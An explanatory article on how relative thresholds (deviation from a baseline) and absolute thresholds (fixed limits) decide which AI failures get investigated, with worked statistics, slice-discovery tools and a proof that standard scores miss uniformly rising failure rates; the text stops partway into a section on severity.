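# Relative and absolute thresholds for deciding which AI failures need attention

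## What relative and absolute thresholds are

In AI testing and monitoring, a threshold is a rule for deciding when a failure needs attention. A relative threshold flags a result that is far enough from a baseline, such as the system's average failure rate or the failure rate of its previous version or another system. An absolute threshold flags a result that exceeds a level the team fixed in advance, regardless of the system's other results. The two can lead to completely different conclusions about the same set of test results.

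Teams need rules of this sort because investigating a failure usually takes far more work than finding one. A script can put thousands of prompts to a model overnight, but working out why one answer went wrong means reading the transcript, checking that the test was sound, and perhaps running it again. Research projects also limit how many failures they investigate. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares how well AI agents perform in English and in ten other languages. It diagnosed only a sample of the tasks that agents passed in English and failed in another language, about twelve for each combination of language and capability. Triage means deciding, before such work begins, which failures to investigate first, which later, and which not at all.

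### Failures and how to count them

A failure is an interaction in which the system does something it should not do, or does not do something it should. Tests can also fail for reasons other than the agent's behavior. Before attributing a failed test to the agent, *OmnilingualGAIA2* first rules out a crash in the testing infrastructure, then a bad translation of the task, then a wrong grade from the grading program. The crashes clustered in particular languages, and correcting for them changed the project's earlier estimates more than any other revision.

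A team has to group failures into types before it can count them, and there is more than one sensible way to do this. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automatic method for diagnosing language models, defines a failure mode as a structured set of cases on which the model fails consistently. It groups cases by both the question's topic and how the model went wrong, then compares failures with similar questions the model got right to find where the weakness stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a more practical test, which assigns two incidents to different modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught.

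Once the types are settled, three quantities describe each of them. The failure rate is the share of tested or real interactions in which that type of failure occurs. Severity is how much harm one occurrence does. Exposure is how many interactions take place over some period, such as a week. Multiplying rate by exposure gives the expected number of failures:

expected failures per week = failure rate × interactions per week

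That formula doesn't include severity, so a garbled table and advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine each count as one failure. A team has to account for severity separately.

### An example assistant

Consider an invented AI assistant that holds one million conversations a week. Its team has tested it for eight types of failure, each on 2,000 conversations, with these results:

| Failure type | Failures in 2,000 conversations | Failure rate | Expected failures per week |
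|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 20 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Ignored instruction | 24 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Wrong refusal (declining a harmless request) | 18 | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| Made-up citation | 22 | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Privacy leak | 20 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Rude tone | 26 | 1.3% | 13,000 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 16 | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Broken format | 60 | 3.0% | 30,000 |

The weekly figures depend on the tested conversations resembling real ones. If they do, the assistant produces about 103,000 failures a week, too many for any team to read.

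Seven of the eight rates lie between 0.8% and 1.3%. Broken format, at 3.0%, is more than twice as common as the next most common failure, so a rule that flags whatever stands far above the rest would pick it out and nothing else. It is also the least harmful failure in the table. The user sees a list with stray symbols in it, sighs, and asks again. Unsafe medical advice has the lowest rate of all and would sit at the bottom of any list sorted by rate, yet it occurs about 8,000 times a week, and a single occurrence could injure someone. (Sixteen failures is a small count. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.3%, so unsafe medical advice may not really be the rarest type, but even the low end means some 5,000 cases a week.)

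An absolute threshold can reverse the order. If the team sets a limit for unsafe medical advice in advance, any limit below 0.8% flags that failure, even if its rate looks ordinary compared with the other seven. The same team might accept a 3.0% rate of formatting failures.

Absolute thresholds account for severity only if someone sets a stricter limit for the more harmful failures. If the team set one limit of 1.0% for every type, it would flag ignored instructions, made-up citations, rude tone and broken format, but not unsafe medical advice. The result also depends on how the team groups failures. Made-up citations occur in 1.1% of conversations, which exceeds a 1.0% limit. If the team split them into legal, medical and academic citations, each new type could fall well below the same limit even though the assistant had not improved.

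### Three baselines

"Relative" leaves open what the result is relative to, and teams use at least three different baselines.

One baseline is the rest of the system's own results, meaning its other failure types or its other slices. A slice is a subset of cases with something in common, such as one language or one kind of request. Broken format stands out against this baseline. *OmnilingualGAIA2* has two triage modes. The first uses this kind of baseline and keeps a task for investigation only if the agent passes it in English and fails it in the other language. The second has no baseline and keeps every failing run, so it is the only mode that keeps a task the agent fails in every language.

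A failure's rate also depends on which slice of conversations is counted. The 0.8% for unsafe medical advice is a share of all conversations, including those unrelated to health. If a tenth of the conversations concerned health and contained all the unsafe advice, the rate within that slice would be 8%. Comparing rates across slices would then reveal a problem that is hidden when comparing failure types.

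Another common baseline is an earlier version of the same system. The team compares each failure type's results across the two versions, regardless of the results for the other seven types. A worse result in the new version is called a regression. If the last version broke the format 3.0% of the time and the new one does too, that is not a regression.

The third baseline is other systems, such as a competitor's assistant or the models already on the market. These comparisons come up mostly in arguments about severe risks, where the risk a model adds to a stated baseline is called marginal risk.

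The same failure rate can pass against one baseline and fail against another. The assistant's 0.8% rate of unsafe medical advice is below its average of about 1.3% across the eight types. It would also compare well with a competitor's rate of 1.6%. But if the previous version's rate was 0.4%, the rate has doubled. Readers therefore need to know which baseline the team used to interpret a report that a failure is "above baseline".

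A threshold is relative if the level it permits changes when the baseline changes, whether the team writes the rule as a difference, a ratio or a rank. Suppose a new version's failure rate may be "no more than 0.5 points worse than before". If the previous version gave unsafe medical advice in 0.8% of conversations, the rule permits 1.3%; if the previous version did so in 3.0%, the rule permits 3.5%. This makes it a relative threshold, even though statisticians call a difference in percentage points an absolute difference to distinguish it from a ratio. An absolute threshold would permit the same rate in both cases.

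### Control limits and specification limits

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, devised the control chart, which plots a measurement of a factory's product over time. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that the chart has a centre line at the process average and a control limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away in the United States. The standard deviation measures how widely results typically scatter around their average. A point outside the limits calls for an investigation. The method compares today's output with earlier output (Prins, *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*), so control limits are a relative threshold with the past as the baseline.

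Specification limits, by contrast, depend on what the designer or the customer will accept. The statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that "control limits are not specification limits," because control limits are calculated from the output. He described a worker making wheels whose results stayed within the control limits but who still occasionally made a defective wheel. Deming blamed the production system, not the worker, who had nothing further to offer.

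NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives an example in which parts must measure between 8 and 20, and the process makes parts that average 16 with a standard deviation of 2. Control limits for single parts, set three standard deviations either side of the average, are 10 and 22, so a part that measures 21 is defective but triggers no alarm. If the average were 30 with the same standard deviation, a case NIST doesn't include, the control limits would be 24 and 36. The chart would then show a stable process even though almost every part would be defective.

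Quality engineers have names for these combinations. SPC for Excel's *Control Limits and Specifications* (2022) lists four states, which the statistician Donald Wheeler named. A stable process with some output outside the specification is in the "threshold state", and it will keep making bad parts until someone changes it fundamentally. An unstable process whose output all happens to meet the specification is on the "brink of chaos". Hospitals use the same comparison. *Making data count The Essentials*, a guide for staff of Britain's National Health Service, teaches them to compare a process's limits with a target line to see whether it will meet the target always, sometimes or never.

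In these terms, a rate of unsafe medical advice that stays near 0.8% week after week is in statistical control. A chart of past weeks can't show whether 0.8% is acceptable, because that depends on the specification.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests

Education has a similar distinction between norm-referenced readings of a test score, which compare a student with other students, and criterion-referenced readings, which compare the student with a described skill or body of knowledge. The psychologist Robert Glaser popularized the idea of criterion-referenced readings in a 1963 article, though Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces the term to a 1962 chapter by Glaser and David Klaus.

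James Popham, who helped develop the field, recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) that Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War by ranking them against earlier trainees. Ranking suited this purpose because the armed forces had limited places and wanted the best candidates. In the late 1950s, Glaser took up programmed instruction, a way of teaching in small steps that its designers revised until nearly every student succeeded. Scores then bunched near the top, so a student's rank no longer meant much. In his 1963 article, quoted in Livingston's *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (1980), Glaser proposed measures that would "depend on an absolute standard of quality".

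Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from 250 hard words. A student who can spell 90% of them might be at the 98th percentile, the 78th or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group spells. The percentile helps a school that has to choose which students get extra lessons, but it is of little use for deciding whether this student has learned the words.

Popham also insists that the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of a score, not tests themselves. The same holds for relative and absolute readings of a failure rate. If a team has both a baseline and a limit, it can interpret the 0.8% figure both ways from a single round of testing.

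The parallel with absolute thresholds is close but imperfect. According to Glass, Glaser used "criterion" mainly to mean a description of what a student can do at each level of skill, and other writers later took it to mean a pass mark. Glass distrusted all pass marks and thought they could only be set arbitrarily. In one of his examples, two items from a reading test were both meant to check whether second-grade pupils recognise the same vowel sound. When asked to mark the word "firm", 56% got it right, compared with 88% for "girl". A standard of eight correct out of ten would be harsh if the items were like "firm" and lenient if they were like "girl".

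Absolute thresholds can still work for AI systems despite that objection, but what a threshold means depends on the conversations it is applied to. The example assistant's 0.8% came from one set of 2,000 conversations. Harder medical questions would probably have produced a higher rate from the same assistant, so a limit of, say, 0.5% would be harder to meet on those questions than on the original set. A team that sets a limit in advance must also specify the kind of conversations it applies to.

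## Flagging failures against a system's own baseline

To use a relative threshold, a team makes several choices, each of which can change which failures get attention. It sorts failures into types or slices, chooses a baseline and a statistic to measure distance from it, and accounts for chance variation. Then it either flags every result past a cutoff or ranks the results and starts from the top.

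### Groups and baselines

The example assistant's results are grouped by failure type, but the team could also group them by language. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 conversations tested for made-up citations were in Swahili, and 8 of the 22 failures occurred there. The failure rate would then be 8% in Swahili and 0.7% (14 in 1,900) in all other languages combined, a difference the overall rate of 1.1% doesn't show.

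The simplest baseline is the mean, but it includes the result being examined, so an extreme result pulls the baseline toward itself. Including the broken-format result raises the assistant's mean failure rate from 1.04% to 1.29% but raises the median, or middle value, only from 1.0% to 1.05%.

Another option is to compare a slice with all the cases outside it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this for groups of patients. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for the same kind of analysis, uses a narrower comparison when several attributes define a group. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves out older women and young men. This sharpens the contrast but no longer shows how the group compares with everyone else.

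Any baseline should group things that are expected to behave alike. New Relic's *Outlier detection*, a guide to finding servers that behave abnormally, recommends comparing servers within the same environment, region or service. It warns against dividing them too finely, because a group of two or three has no clear norm.

### Differences, ratios and effect sizes

A team can measure the distance from a baseline in several ways, and they don't always agree. This table compares broken format with the other seven failure types, and made-up citations in Swahili with made-up citations in other languages:

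| Statistic | Broken format | Made-up citations in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Baseline rate | 1.04% | 0.74% |
| Difference | 2.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Ratio | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| Effect size | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The difference between the failure rate on a topic and the overall failure rate is the number of extra failures per hundred conversations. The ratio of the two rates is more sensitive to rare failures, sometimes too sensitive. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations overall but 5 of every 100,000 on some topic, the ratio is 5, yet a million conversations on that topic would produce only 40 extra failures.

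Effect size divides the difference by how much individual cases vary. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, used it in Slice Finder, the tool that began research on finding weak slices automatically. Their formula is

effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. An effect size of 1 means that the two groups differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

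The table's effect sizes come from counting each failure as a loss of 1 and each success as 0. Neither would pass the cutoff of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, even though broken format affects about 30,000 conversations a week. When failures are rare, the variance is large compared with the difference in rates, so effect size suits graded losses better than rare yes-or-no failures.

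### Standard scores and their ceiling

The standard score is the most familiar statistic for finding outliers. The assistant's eight failure rates have a mean of 1.29% and a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points, so the standard score for broken format is (3.0 − 1.29) / 0.71, or 2.4. A rule that flags anything more than two standard deviations above the mean would catch it, but the three-standard-deviation rule familiar from control charts would not.

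In fact, the stricter rule could not flag any of the eight types, no matter how badly the assistant performed. An extreme value raises the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean, and this puts a ceiling on its score. The ceiling follows from a short calculation:

1. Take n values, and let d be the largest value's distance above the mean. Distances from the mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 distances add up to −d.
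2. The squares of those other distances have the smallest possible sum when all of them equal −d/(n − 1). That sum is d²/(n − 1).
3. The sum of all n squares is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1), which equals d² × n/(n − 1).
4. The variance is this sum divided by n − 1, so the standard deviation is at least d√n/(n − 1).
5. Dividing d by the standard deviation gives a score of at most (n − 1)/√n.

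With eight values, the highest possible score is 2.47, and broken format has almost reached it. If half of all conversations had broken formatting, the score would still be about 2.47. The maximum is 2.85 for ten values and 3.02 for eleven, so a three-standard-deviation rule can never flag a failure when there are ten or fewer failure types. The statistician Ronald Shiffler published this bound in *Maximum Z Scores and Outliers* (1988), which points out that a data set needs at least 18 values to contain an outlier of more than four standard deviations.

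Two bad results can also mask each other. If rude tone rose to 3.0% as well, the mean would rise to 1.5% and the standard deviation to 0.93. Both failures would then score 1.6, so even the two-standard-deviation rule would no longer flag anything, although the assistant had got worse.

Using medians avoids most of this. The team finds how far each rate is from the median of 1.05%, then takes the median of those distances, which is 0.15 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 0.22, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Broken format then scores (3.0 − 1.05) / 0.22, or 8.8, far above the usual cutoff of 3.5. If rude tone also rose to 3.0%, both would score 8.8.

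The median method would fail if five of the eight types had exactly the same rate, because the median distance would be zero and any other rate would get an infinite score. The security scanner garak, which compares a language model with a set of other models, has a similar problem when those models perform alike. According to garak's *Calibration*, it never lets the standard deviation fall below a fixed minimum. A team using medians could set a minimum for the median distance in the same way.

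Another solution is to keep the mean but remove outliers one at a time. The generalized ESD test in NIST's handbook calculates the largest standard score, removes that value and recalculates, up to a number of rounds chosen beforehand. Each round has its own limit, which depends on how many values remain. With broken format and rude tone both at 3.0%, the highest score in the first round is 1.6, below the limit of 2.13. After removing one of them, the other scores 2.2, above the new limit of 2.02. The test counts outliers up to the last round that exceeds its limit, so it flags both. (The limits are only approximate for so few values.)

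### Sampling noise

All these calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but a different sample of 2,000 conversations would give slightly different rates. For a failure with a true rate near 1%, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.23 percentage points (the standard error).

The other seven types' rates have a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, which is no more than one would expect if all seven had the same true rate, so their order in the table may be due to chance. Broken format's rate is 2.0 points above the others' combined rate. That difference is more than seven times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

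Error rates are much noisier for small slices of data. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares how often a content-moderation system wrongly flags harmless items in different languages. This error rate was 7.97 percentage points higher for items with no confidently detected language than for English items. But the first group had only 12 harmless items, and the 95% confidence interval for its error rate ran from 5% to 45%. None of the paper's comparisons between languages was statistically significant. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the small group's true error rate had reached about 45% to 50%.

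A team can set a minimum slice size, or rank slices by the lower end of the confidence interval instead of by the measured rate. One failure in 12 conversations is 8.3%, slightly above Swahili's 8 in 100, or 8.0%. But the interval starts at 1.5% for the smaller slice and 4.1% for Swahili, so ranking by the lower end puts Swahili first.

### Many comparisons at once

Even a careful test produces false alarms if a team runs it often enough. At the usual significance level, each test has a 5% chance of flagging a slice that is no worse than the rest. Chung and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one false alarm in eight independent tests as 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If the assistant's team tested all eight failure types in 20 languages, it would run 160 tests and could expect about eight false alarms even if no language were worse than another.

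There are several standard corrections:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 160 tests, a result must have a probability below about 0.03% of arising by chance. The Swahili result easily passes, since chance would produce it less than once in 100,000 tries.
- Holm's method sorts the results from least to most likely to be chance. It compares the first with 5%/160, the second with 5%/159 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real problems.
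- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. At 10%, a list of 20 flags should contain about two false ones at most, on average.

Benjamini–Hochberg is often the best fit for triage, because a false alarm leads to one wasted investigation. The number of tests must include every slice the team looked at. If someone scans 20 languages, notices Swahili and then tests only Swahili, the correction still has to cover all 20. For this reason, *meval* warns against choosing subgroups after seeing the results.

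The worst of many results also tends to look worse than it is. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated a moderation system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates averaged 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases per language, it averaged 4.6.

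They recommend shuffling the results among languages many times, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, and checking whether the real gap is larger than the shuffled gaps. They estimate that when the usual error rate is 10%, a team needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a 5-point gap.

### Automatic slice discovery

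A team is unlikely to check for made-up citations in Swahili unless it suspects a problem. Slice discovery automates the search for groups of cases, called slices, where a model does worse. Slice Finder starts with slices defined by one property, such as "married", and compares the model's loss in each slice with its loss on all other cases. It then tests slices with a large enough effect size for statistical significance. If a slice passes both checks, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't divide it further. Otherwise, it adds a second property, such as "married and over 60", and repeats the checks. It gives priority to slices with fewer properties and more cases, and stops after finding k slices.

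The number of tests in the search isn't known in advance, so Slice Finder controls false alarms with a method called alpha-investing. This method starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and restores some after each discovery.

For a model that predicted income from 30,000 census records, Slice Finder ranked married people first, a slice of 14,065 records with an effect size of 0.58. Chung and colleagues also planted weak slices in the data by randomly flipping labels. They then reported how well the records in the tool's slices overlapped with those in the planted ones, not how many planted slices the tool found. Slice Finder's exhaustive search did better than a decision tree, and both beat ordinary clustering. Some of the tool's apparent mistakes on the census data may have been real weaknesses that existed before the planting.

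Conversations have no ready-made columns for marital status or income, so methods for language models have to create the categories first. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each benchmark question tests, then clusters the descriptions into a tree, from broad skills such as algebra to narrow ones. At each branch, it tests whether the evaluated model's accuracy is significantly below a cutoff. It flags a broad skill only if all its sufficiently large sub-skills are weak too, so that a weakness in abstract algebra alone doesn't lead it to flag algebra in general.

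Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in simulated results for each of two benchmarks. *EvalTree* matched the planted weaknesses better than two earlier methods for most list lengths, again measured by overlap. *EvalTree* doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, and Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the cutoff. They call weakness "inherently a relative concept", but the user sets the cutoff as a level of accuracy. It is a relative threshold only if the user bases it on the model's own results, such as its overall accuracy.

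Other methods differ in where they get cases and how much they rely on people. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to confirm whether selected errors belonged together. For several known slices of toxic comments, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for text on which one language model does better than another, partly because it is often unclear whether generated text is "incorrect".

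*ProbeLLM* writes new test questions and concentrates on areas where the model has already failed. This finds failures well but inflates the failure rate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed 86% of the questions in a search that started from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Such a figure isn't comparable with a baseline from ordinary conversations.

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*. Their procedure, JANUS, takes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and calculates the difference in error rates between cases with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. For a given cutoff, it estimates the share of false discoveries as

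(number of real properties / number of decoys) × decoys above the cutoff / real properties above the cutoff

If six of 10 real properties and four of 200 decoys exceed a cutoff, for instance, the estimate is (10/200) × 4 / 6, or about 3%. JANUS chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on separate cases, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

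Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, the model answered deliberately difficult questions that required looking up codes in tables. It failed 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties, five of which were versions of that weakness. On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the properties (7 for one benchmark and 41 for the other). SliceLine, a slice-discovery tool without these checks, still found groups with error rates of 55–57% on one benchmark and 85–93% on the other.

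A separate analysis of the second benchmark shows why the extra check matters. Questions dense with names and other entities had an error rate 36 points lower than other questions in the first set of cases, but only 5 points lower in the second.

JANUS also produces false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs in the setup with 41 properties, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. It also misses many real patterns. When a simulated property raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The rate reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points, depending on the setup. An audit of about a hundred questions that finds no weak slices is therefore poor evidence that there aren't any.

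### A scanning tool's default

Many teams use the relative threshold that comes with their software. Deepchecks, a tool for checking machine-learning models, has a check called *WeakSegmentsPerformance* that finds the segment of the data with the lowest score and compares it with the average. According to the documentation, the check fails by default if the segment's score is more than 20% below the average. If average accuracy is 90%, the weakest segment needs at least 72%.

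This default works poorly for rare failures because it uses success scores. The example assistant avoids made-up citations in 98.9% of conversations, so a segment could fall to about 79% and still pass. The Swahili segment passes at 92%, only 7% below the average, even though its failure rate is about eleven times that of other languages. A team that cares about rare failures should apply the ratio to failure rates instead.

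Defaults also vary. Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors* describes an older scanner that reported any slice more than 5% away from the overall score. One Giskard report on a text classifier flagged three slices that scored 20.89%, 7.59% and 5.69% below the overall score. Deepchecks' default would have flagged only the first. The older scanner could also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but this option was experimental and off by default. In a GitHub comment, kddubey (2024) objected that the worst drops among hundreds of combinations of slice and metric are probably overestimates, and asked whether anyone had tested how reliable the alerts were. Giskard does not plan to include this automatic scan for tabular models in version 3.

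### Reviewing the worst few each week

Some teams skip the cutoff and investigate the worst k failures each week, where k depends on how much time they have. If the assistant's team has 30 hours a week and an investigation takes about ten hours, k is three. The team would investigate broken format, rude tone and ignored instructions.

This is also a relative threshold, because the cutoff for entering the queue depends on the rates of the other failures. This week the cutoff is 1.2%. If every rate doubled, it would rise to 2.4%, but the team would still investigate three failures, as it would if every rate fell to nearly zero. The rule keeps the workload predictable, but the length of the queue doesn't show how well the system is doing.

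Only the top place in this queue is secure. Rude tone is at 1.3% and unsafe medical advice is at 0.8%, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, so another round of testing could easily reverse their order. Differences this small are a poor basis for deciding how the team spends 20 hours, so it could give the other two places to the most harmful failures, starting with unsafe medical advice. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) notes that without priorities, analysts spend as much effort on minor anomalies as on critical failures, and it ranks failures by severity, probability and exposure together.

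The team also needs a rule for failures it already understands. Broken formatting will top the queue every week until someone fixes it, and investigating it again would teach the team little. Once the team knows the cause of a failure, it should move that failure to a repair list to make room in the queue for another.

*CASPER* (2026) ranks slices for retesting after a change to a system based on a language model. *CB-SLICE* (2026), another slice-discovery method, includes a criterion for deciding how many slices to report. In a weekly queue, though, that number usually depends on how many hours people have to review them.

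### The case for relative flags

The main practical advantage of relative flags is that a team can start using them immediately. Nobody has to agree on how many rude answers are acceptable before noticing that the assistant is much ruder in one language than in the others. This is especially useful for new kinds of failure, where there may be no standard to borrow. (It is also why relative flags miss a system that fails equally often everywhere.)

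Relative thresholds also find problems that a good average hides. Grafana Labs' *Outlier detection* describes a group of 20 servers in which one is running at 95% of capacity. If the other 19 were at 40%, the average would be below 43%, and an alarm on the average would not go off. Language models have similar weak spots. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

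The differences can be much larger in safety systems. Sabadin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a model that detects harmful messages, on hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults. It missed between 9% and 24% of them in nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin script. Those gaps are far too large to come from the sampling effect the researchers warn about.

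A local weakness is often easier to fix than a general one, because the system's success elsewhere shows it can do at least part of the task. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training small language models on extra synthetic examples. Examples aimed at the weaknesses *EvalTree* had found improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as the same number of examples aimed at mathematics in general.

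Sometimes a flagged failure comes from a defect in the test. When Zeng and colleagues applied *EvalTree* to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on sensitive conversations, below much weaker models. Many of those conversations contained toxic requests, which GPT-4 tended to refuse, and voters preferred models that complied.

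## Why relative flags miss uniformly high risk

A weekly queue of the three worst failures keeps the same three entries if every failure rate doubles. Standard scores have the same weakness. They don't change if all the rates are multiplied by the same positive number or rise by the same number of percentage points, so no cutoff can detect the change.

### The proof

Suppose n failure rates have mean m and standard deviation s. The standard score of a rate x is (x − m)/s. Now suppose every rate changes from x to ax + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

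1. The mean becomes am + b.
2. Each rate's distance from the mean becomes (ax + b) − (am + b), which equals a(x − m). The b has dropped out.
3. The standard deviation depends only on those distances, so it becomes as.
4. The new score is a(x − m)/(as), which equals (x − m)/s, the old score.

The table applies this to the example assistant, first multiplying its rates by ten and then adding 20 points to each of the original rates:

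| Failure type | Original rate | Ten times higher | 20 points higher | Standard score in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 1.0% | 10% | 21.0% | −0.4 |
| Ignored instruction | 1.2% | 12% | 21.2% | −0.1 |
| Wrong refusal | 0.9% | 9% | 20.9% | −0.5 |
| Made-up citation | 1.1% | 11% | 21.1% | −0.3 |
| Privacy leak | 1.0% | 10% | 21.0% | −0.4 |
| Rude tone | 1.3% | 13% | 21.3% | 0.0 |
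| Unsafe medical advice | 0.8% | 8% | 20.8% | −0.7 |
| Broken format | 3.0% | 30% | 23.0% | 2.4 |

With failure rates ten times higher, the assistant gives unsafe medical advice 80,000 times a week and averages slightly more than one failure per conversation. A rule that flags scores above 2 still selects only broken format, and unsafe medical advice has the lowest score in the table in every case.

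Switching to medians doesn't help. The median and the typical distance from it change in the same way as the mean and standard deviation, so broken format scores 8.8 in all three cases. Ranks don't change either. Ratios and differences each respond to only one of the two changes. Broken format's rate is 2.9 times the average of the other seven. Multiplying every rate by ten doesn't change that ratio, but adding 20 points to each reduces it to 1.1. The difference of 2.0 points stays the same after the addition but grows to 19.6 points after the multiplication. A rule that flagged anything more than one point above the median would therefore start to flag rude tone and ignored instructions once the rates were ten times higher. It would still miss unsafe medical advice, which would be 2.5 points below the median.

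By the same proof, the scores don't change when every rate falls by the same proportion. If the team cut every rate by 90%, the broken format rate would fall to 0.3%, but its score would still be 2.4.

A shared cause, such as a weaker underlying model, can raise all the failure rates at once. In practice they seldom rise in exact proportion, but the closer they come to doing so, the less the scores change.

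### Tests that allow for sampling noise

Significance tests don't have this exact invariance because they also depend on how much a measured rate varies by chance. For fairly rare failures, the standard error grows roughly with the square root of the rate. Multiplying every rate by ten therefore multiplies the differences by ten but the standard errors by only about three, so the differences become easier to detect.

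In the original results, the rate of rude tone is 1.2 standard errors above that of the other ordinary types (all except broken format), which could easily be chance. If rates were ten times higher and the number of conversations stayed the same, the gap would be 4.1 standard errors, and a significance test would flag rude tone. So the list of flags does get longer as the assistant gets worse.

At a rate of 0.8%, unsafe medical advice is about 1.2 standard errors below the other ordinary failure types, and at 8% it is 3.8 below. At the higher rate, the test would correctly show that the assistant is significantly better at avoiding unsafe medical advice than at avoiding most other failures. This has no bearing on whether 80,000 cases a week are acceptable.

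Adding 20 points to every rate has the opposite effect. The differences stay the same while the noise increases, so broken format drops from 7.3 standard errors above the rest to 2.0. The assistant would be far worse, but there would be weaker evidence that any failure type stood out. Larger samples would make these comparisons more precise, but they would still only compare failure types with each other.

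### How one extreme failure hides another

Relative flags can also miss a failure that has risen on its own, because one bad result can mask another. Suppose a software bug raises the rate of broken format to 20% in the same week that privacy leaks rise from 1.0% to 4.0%. The mean is then 3.8% and the standard deviation 6.6 points, so privacy leaks have a score of 0.03, almost exactly average. Without broken format in the calculation, their score would be 2.2 and the two-standard-deviation rule would flag them. The median method largely removes masking, though not the invariance problem, and gives privacy leaks a score of 9.6 even with broken format included.

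Drug regulators have dealt with masking for years. They collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects, and because those reports don't show how many people took each drug, analysts can't calculate an ordinary rate. They use a relative signal instead:

reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the side effect / share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

A common screening rule divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a side effect by the share for all other drugs. To flag the drug, it requires a ratio of at least 2, a minimum number of reports and a test for chance. If another drug is well known for the same side effect, its reports raise the share for other drugs and lower the ratio. If 2% of a drug's reports mention muscle damage, compared with 1.5% for all other drugs, the ratio is 1.3 and the rule doesn't flag the drug. If one well-known drug accounts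 for most of that 1.5%, and the share without it is 0.5%, excluding that drug raises the ratio to 4.

Wang, Hochberg and colleagues measured how often this happens in *An Experimental Investigation of Masking in the US FDA Adverse Event Reporting System Database*, published in 2010. Their initial analysis of 63 side effects flagged 8,719 pairs of drug and side effect. When they removed the reports for dominant drugs and reran the analysis, 38 to 156 new pairs appeared, an increase of 0.4% to 1.8%, depending on how they chose which drugs to remove. They could check a few of the new pairs for outside evidence that the drug caused the side effect, and none of those had strong support.

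So masking was real but minor in that database. This offers little reassurance to a team testing an AI system, because the database covers so many drugs that one can rarely dominate the comparison. In a table of eight failure types, each one carries an eighth of the weight in the mean.

### Adding harmless failure types

The baseline also depends on which failures the team counts. Suppose the team flags any failure whose rate is more than twice the average. The average is 1.29%, so the cutoff is 2.6%, and only broken format exceeds it. The team then starts tracking twelve trivial failures, such as double spaces and inconsistent capital letters, each with a rate of 0.1%. The average falls to 0.58% and the cutoff to 1.15%. The team now flags ignored instructions and rude tone too, although the assistant hasn't changed.

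Common but harmless failures have the opposite effect. If the team instead added overlong answers at 6% and unnecessary emoji at 5%, the standard score for broken format would fall from 2.4 to 0.5, and only overlong answers would score above 2.

Teams can shift the baseline for relative flags without trying to game the system. They add tests for many reasons, often because a test is easy to write, and each new test changes the baseline for the others.

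### Equal rates, unequal harm

Failure rates don't account for severity, so wrong facts and privacy leaks, both at 1.0%, get identical scores.

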